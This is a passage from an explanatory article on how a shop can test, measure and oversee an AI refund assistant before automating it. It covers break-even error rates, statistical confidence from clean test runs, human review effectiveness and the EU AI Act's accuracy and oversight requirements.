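| Can the shop undo it? | Yes | Sometimes | Only with a backup |
| Would anyone notice? | Usually within a day | Rarely, if the customer gains | Perhaps months later |
| Dependence on earlier information | Low | High | High |
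| Automatic check | Hardly needed | Partial | Dates and legal holds |
| Reasonable start | Unsupervised, with spot checks | A person approves each payment | The model proposes, a person approves |

### The break-even error rate

For refunds, the answers are mixed, so the manager needs numbers. Suppose that automating a case saves 5 dollars of staff time, and that an undetected error costs 300 dollars on average. If the assistant makes such an error with probability *p*, the expected gain per case is:

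gain = 5 − 300p

The shop breaks even when the error rate *p* is 5/300, or 1.67 percent, which is one error in 60 cases. It gains 2 dollars per case at an error rate of 1 percent and loses 4 dollars per case at 3 percent.

A check that catches errors before payment raises the break-even error rate. If it catches 80 percent of errors and each caught error costs 20 dollars to resolve, the average error costs 76 dollars (0.2 · 300 + 0.8 · 20). The break-even rate is then 5/76, or 6.6 percent.

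The average cost of an error doesn't show how large the worst loss could be. Pan, Hong and Xie warn that most failures of agents are harmless but a few are catastrophic. For example, the average is 300 dollars if 99 errors in 100 cost 100 dollars each and the other costs 20,100. If the harness blocked payments above 200 dollars, and this limited the worst loss to 200 dollars, the average would fall to 101 dollars and the break-even rate would rise to about 5 percent.

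### How many test runs are enough

No test can measure the error rate exactly, but a run of successes sets a limit on how high it is likely to be. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent runs without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 1/0.05, as *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) explains. After 100 clean runs, the manager can therefore say only that the error rate is probably below 3 percent, a rate at which the shop would lose money. She needs 180 clean runs to lower the bound to 1.67 percent. A looser standard takes fewer runs. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing control software, calculates that about 45 clean runs show a failure rate below 5 percent with 90 percent confidence.

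Any error during the test raises the number of runs needed. To show with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is under 1.67 percent, the shop needs about 285 runs if one goes wrong, 380 if two do and 465 if three do. The manager should also choose the number of runs in advance. If she keeps testing until the result looks good, the task is more likely to pass by luck, and the 95 percent confidence no longer holds.

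A useful assistant can fail the test. With a true error rate of 1 percent, it would earn the shop 2 dollars per case but have only a 16 percent chance of completing 180 runs without an error. A longer test that allows a few errors is less likely to reject such an assistant.

Testing also costs money. If a clerk has to work out the right answer to each test case, at 5 dollars a case, 180 cases cost 900 dollars. With an assistant that has an error rate of 0.5 percent, the shop gains 3.50 dollars per refund, so it recovers the cost after about 257 refunds. At 50 refunds a month, that takes about five months, and a new model may be released before then.

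Testing alone is not a practical way to show that a disaster is very rare. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* calculates that showing a failure rate below one in a billion would take about three billion clean runs. According to Rabanser and colleagues, US aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. A shop can't run enough tests to show that a 20,100-dollar mistake is similarly rare, but it can deny the model permission to take the action that would cause one.

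### Which runs count as evidence

The formula assumes that each run is an independent draw from the cases the assistant will meet in real work. Running 18 claims ten times each produces 180 results, but if the assistant handles each claim the same way every time, the shop has tested only 18 cases. The upper bound is then about 15 percent rather than 1.67 percent.

If repeated runs are only partly alike, a standard formula gives the number of independent runs they are worth:

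effective runs = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here *m* is the number of runs per case and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same case. With ten runs per case and a correlation of 0.5, 180 runs give about as much information as 33 independent runs.

Published safety figures can have the same weakness. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined AI developers' reports of zero or nearly zero failures. One OpenAI result came from repeated runs on a single task, and one Anthropic result counted tasks, each attempted 30 times. Neither count can be used directly as *n* in the formula. A reported "0%" also means little without the number of trials and the rounding rule, since one failure in 250 can round to 0%.

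Testing only on easy cases is just as misleading. Suppose the assistant never errs on ordinary refunds but gets 20 percent of difficult ones wrong, and one refund in ten is difficult. Its overall error rate is 2 percent, which is above the break-even rate, but it would get a perfect score on 180 ordinary refunds. A random sample of 180 would contain about 18 difficult refunds, and the assistant would have less than a 3 percent chance of making no errors.

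The shop may want to automate only some of the refunds, such as those where the assistant reports high confidence. It then has to measure errors among those refunds in particular. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes a way to choose such a rule from a pilot in which experts grade the answers. With *r* as the share of all cases that the rule releases without review, and *b* as the share that it releases with a wrong answer, the method looks for a rule with:

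b ≤ α · r

The limit α is the highest acceptable error rate among the released answers, 1.67 percent in the example. The method tests several candidate rules and picks the approved one that automates the most cases. It must correct for the number of candidates, because the best of ten rules may have scored well by chance. With the simplest statistical correction, each of ten rules would need about 318 error-free runs instead of 180.

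Even a well-chosen sample can miss a whole kind of failure. A method developed by I. J. Good and Alan Turing estimates the chance that the next case will reveal a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of cases tested. If 400 test runs turn up six such kinds, the chance is about 6/400, or 1.5 percent. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper bound on this chance that remains valid however long testing continues, so the tester can stop as soon as the bound is low enough. The bound also assumes that the test cases come from the same source as the real ones.

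### Four tests to run first

A random sample estimates the overall error rate but may contain few of the situations where memory and consistency fail, so the shop should create those situations deliberately.

| Test | How to run it on the refund assistant | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Change a fact | Set the cap at 200 dollars, lower it to 100 in a later session, then request 150 in a third | It applies the new cap |
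| Force a compaction | State an approval rule at the start, fill the session until the harness summarizes it, then make a request that the rule forbids | It asks for approval |
| Repeat and rephrase | Submit the same claims several times, in different words | It makes the same correct decision each time |
| Ask for something missing | Ask what delivery date the shop promised a customer when there is no record of one | It reports that it has no record |

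In the first test, the request has to fall between the old and new caps. The tester should also change some facts several times, delete others and refer to customers by shortened names. Pan, Hong and Xie recommend testing how a system with lasting memory handles contradictions and deletions, and whether it recovers its records after a fault.

Like Chen's experiment, the compaction test needs two comparisons, one with the rule but no compaction and one without the rule. If the assistant asks for approval even without the rule, a pass in the main test doesn't show that the rule survived. The session should include as many compactions as a real working day. If the assistant fails, the shop can pin the rule and repeat the test.

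For the third test, the shop could reword each instruction in five ways, as Rabanser and colleagues did, for example by changing "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". The shop should compare decisions and amounts, not the wording of replies, and pass a claim only if every run is correct (pass^k). A majority vote over the runs would hide the inconsistency the test is meant to find.

An assistant that always claimed to have no record would pass the fourth test, so the tester should also include questions the assistant can answer. Pan, Hong and Xie consider a system's behaviour reliable when it detects that its information is incomplete and declines to answer or asks a person.

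Failures in these tests show what to repair before the random sample begins. They don't count toward the error rate, because the tester chose the cases for their difficulty.

### When to test again

A test result applies only to the version of the system that was tested. Pan, Hong and Xie advise retesting the affected parts whenever a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow changes. A new model affects everything, so all four tests need to be repeated on a fresh sample. If the memory store changes, the tests on changed facts and missing information matter most. A new prompt can alter how the assistant treats rules and uncertain cases, even if the engineer meant only to change its tone.

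Rabanser and colleagues also recommend testing the system at regular intervals, because its surroundings change even if the system doesn't. A supplier may rename a field in its database, or customers may start buying a product with different return rules.

Reusing old test cases saves work, but they become a less reliable test each time engineers use them to improve the system. If someone adjusts the prompt until all 180 saved cases pass, the result shows mostly that the prompt suits those cases. The shop needs some cases that nobody has used for tuning. It also has to update the correct answers when its policy changes.

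### Assistance or automation

Rabanser and colleagues recommend requiring greater reliability from agents that have more autonomy. An inconsistent suggestion is an annoyance when a person reviews the agent's work, but it reaches the customer when the agent acts alone. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable as an autonomous system. An organisation could require an agent to reach minimum consistency and safety scores before using it beyond a pilot.

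The refund example broadly supports this, though it suggests that the threshold should depend on how much harm an error would do as well as on autonomy. A 10 percent error rate might be fine for sorting emails without review but far too high for payments.

The shop can also gather evidence about whether to automate by first using the model as an assistant. The model drafts a decision on each claim while a clerk makes the real one, and the shop counts the disagreements that turn out to be the model's mistakes. The clerk should decide before seeing the draft, since otherwise they may agree only because the draft persuaded them.

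Better models would not make all this unnecessary. A future model may well err on fewer than one refund claim in 60, but the shop would still need a test to know that, and a lost note would still mislead the model. Rabanser and colleagues give a different reason, which is that researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve, so models will stay short of perfect accuracy on them. That reason applies less well to the shop, because refund claims don't get harder when a new model comes out.

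People are inconsistent too, so it would be unfair to hold an assistant to a higher standard than the staff meet. If clerks make the same costly error in 1 percent of cases, the assistant breaks even at 2.67 percent, and about 112 clean runs are enough. The shop can measure the staff's error rate by giving them the same test cases.

However, errors by a single assistant tend to cluster. If the shop handles 1,000 claims a month and 5 percent fall between the old and new caps, an assistant with the old note could make 50 wrong payments that month. Several clerks are unlikely to all miss the same memo. On the other hand, correcting the assistant's note once fixes every later case, while some clerks may still miss a memo.

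### How much human review catches

The remaining objection is that human checking takes time and people miss errors. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, reports that when clinicians checked notes made by speech recognition, clinically significant errors fell from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. Omissions were harder to find than wrong statements, because the reader has to notice that something is missing. In simulations, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In real clinics, nearly all drafts needed editing and the time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt that the drafts reduced their workload.

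At 40 dollars an hour, 4.5 minutes of a clerk's time costs 3 dollars, which leaves 2 of the 5 dollars saved on each refund. Whether review is worthwhile depends on the error rate and how many errors the reviewer catches. The table shows the expected gain per case, assuming that fixing a caught error costs nothing extra.

| Assistant's error rate | No review | Reviewer catches 80% | Reviewer catches 40% |
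|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $3.50 | $1.70 | $1.10 |
| 2% | −$1.00 | $0.80 | −$1.60 |
| 5% | −$10.00 | −$1.00 | −$7.00 |

At an error rate of 2 percent, a good reviewer turns a loss into a gain, but a poor one makes the loss worse. Below 1.25 percent, even the good reviewer costs more than the errors they prevent.

Experiments suggest that people have difficulty catching errors when nothing looks wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that gave them correct results, obvious failures or hidden defects. Those who missed the hidden defects were often very confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people reviewing an agent that operates a computer. A new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions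 helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but didn't meaningfully affect their accuracy.

These are small studies of artificial tasks, as is much of the research on the subject, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). A clerk who has handled refunds for years may do better than the participants, or worse at the end of a long day. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says that repeated requests for approval wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex, and that they may eventually lose the skills they need to judge the work.

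*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise agents while they work, because tests can't cover every sequence of actions and reading the output misses some errors. But an agent can act faster than anyone can follow. The shop can reduce this problem by sending people fewer, better-chosen cases, such as large payments and claims on which repeated runs give different answers, and leaving the rest to automatic limits and random audits.

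*VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a safeguard that needs testing. The shop could test its clerk's review by slipping known errors into the review queue, with payments disabled, and counting how many the clerk stops. If the clerk stops 12 of 30, the 40 percent column of the table applies.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

For some uses, the law will limit what an organisation can decide for itself. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, sets extra duties for systems it classes as high-risk. The law firm Reed Smith lists biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and border control among the areas concerned. A system that screens job applicants would fall within these areas, but a shop's refund assistant probably would not.

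*Article 15* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". Providers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions for use. Systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, for instance through backup plans.

The article sets no numerical threshold. The European Commission's *Recital 74*, which explains the requirement, ties it to the system's purpose and the state of the art. The wording also does not clearly require the same answer to the same question. A system that is right 80 percent of the time every month arguably performs consistently, even if it gives different answers to identical applications.

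Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use, which includes understanding its limits, overriding its output and stopping it safely. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context, much as Rabanser and colleagues recommend. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These organisations must also monitor the system and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk. They must keep any logs they control for at least six months, which would help an engineer trace an error to a lost note or a bad search.

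The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

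Article 14 also names automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output, and requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's focus on providers doesn't deal adequately with the design and working conditions that cause the bias. A clerk with 400 approvals to get through may know about automation bias and still approve by reflex. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) sets out ways to check compliance, from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether oversight works. Finding out how often the clerk uses a stop button when it's needed would take an experiment, because a checklist can confirm only that the button is there.
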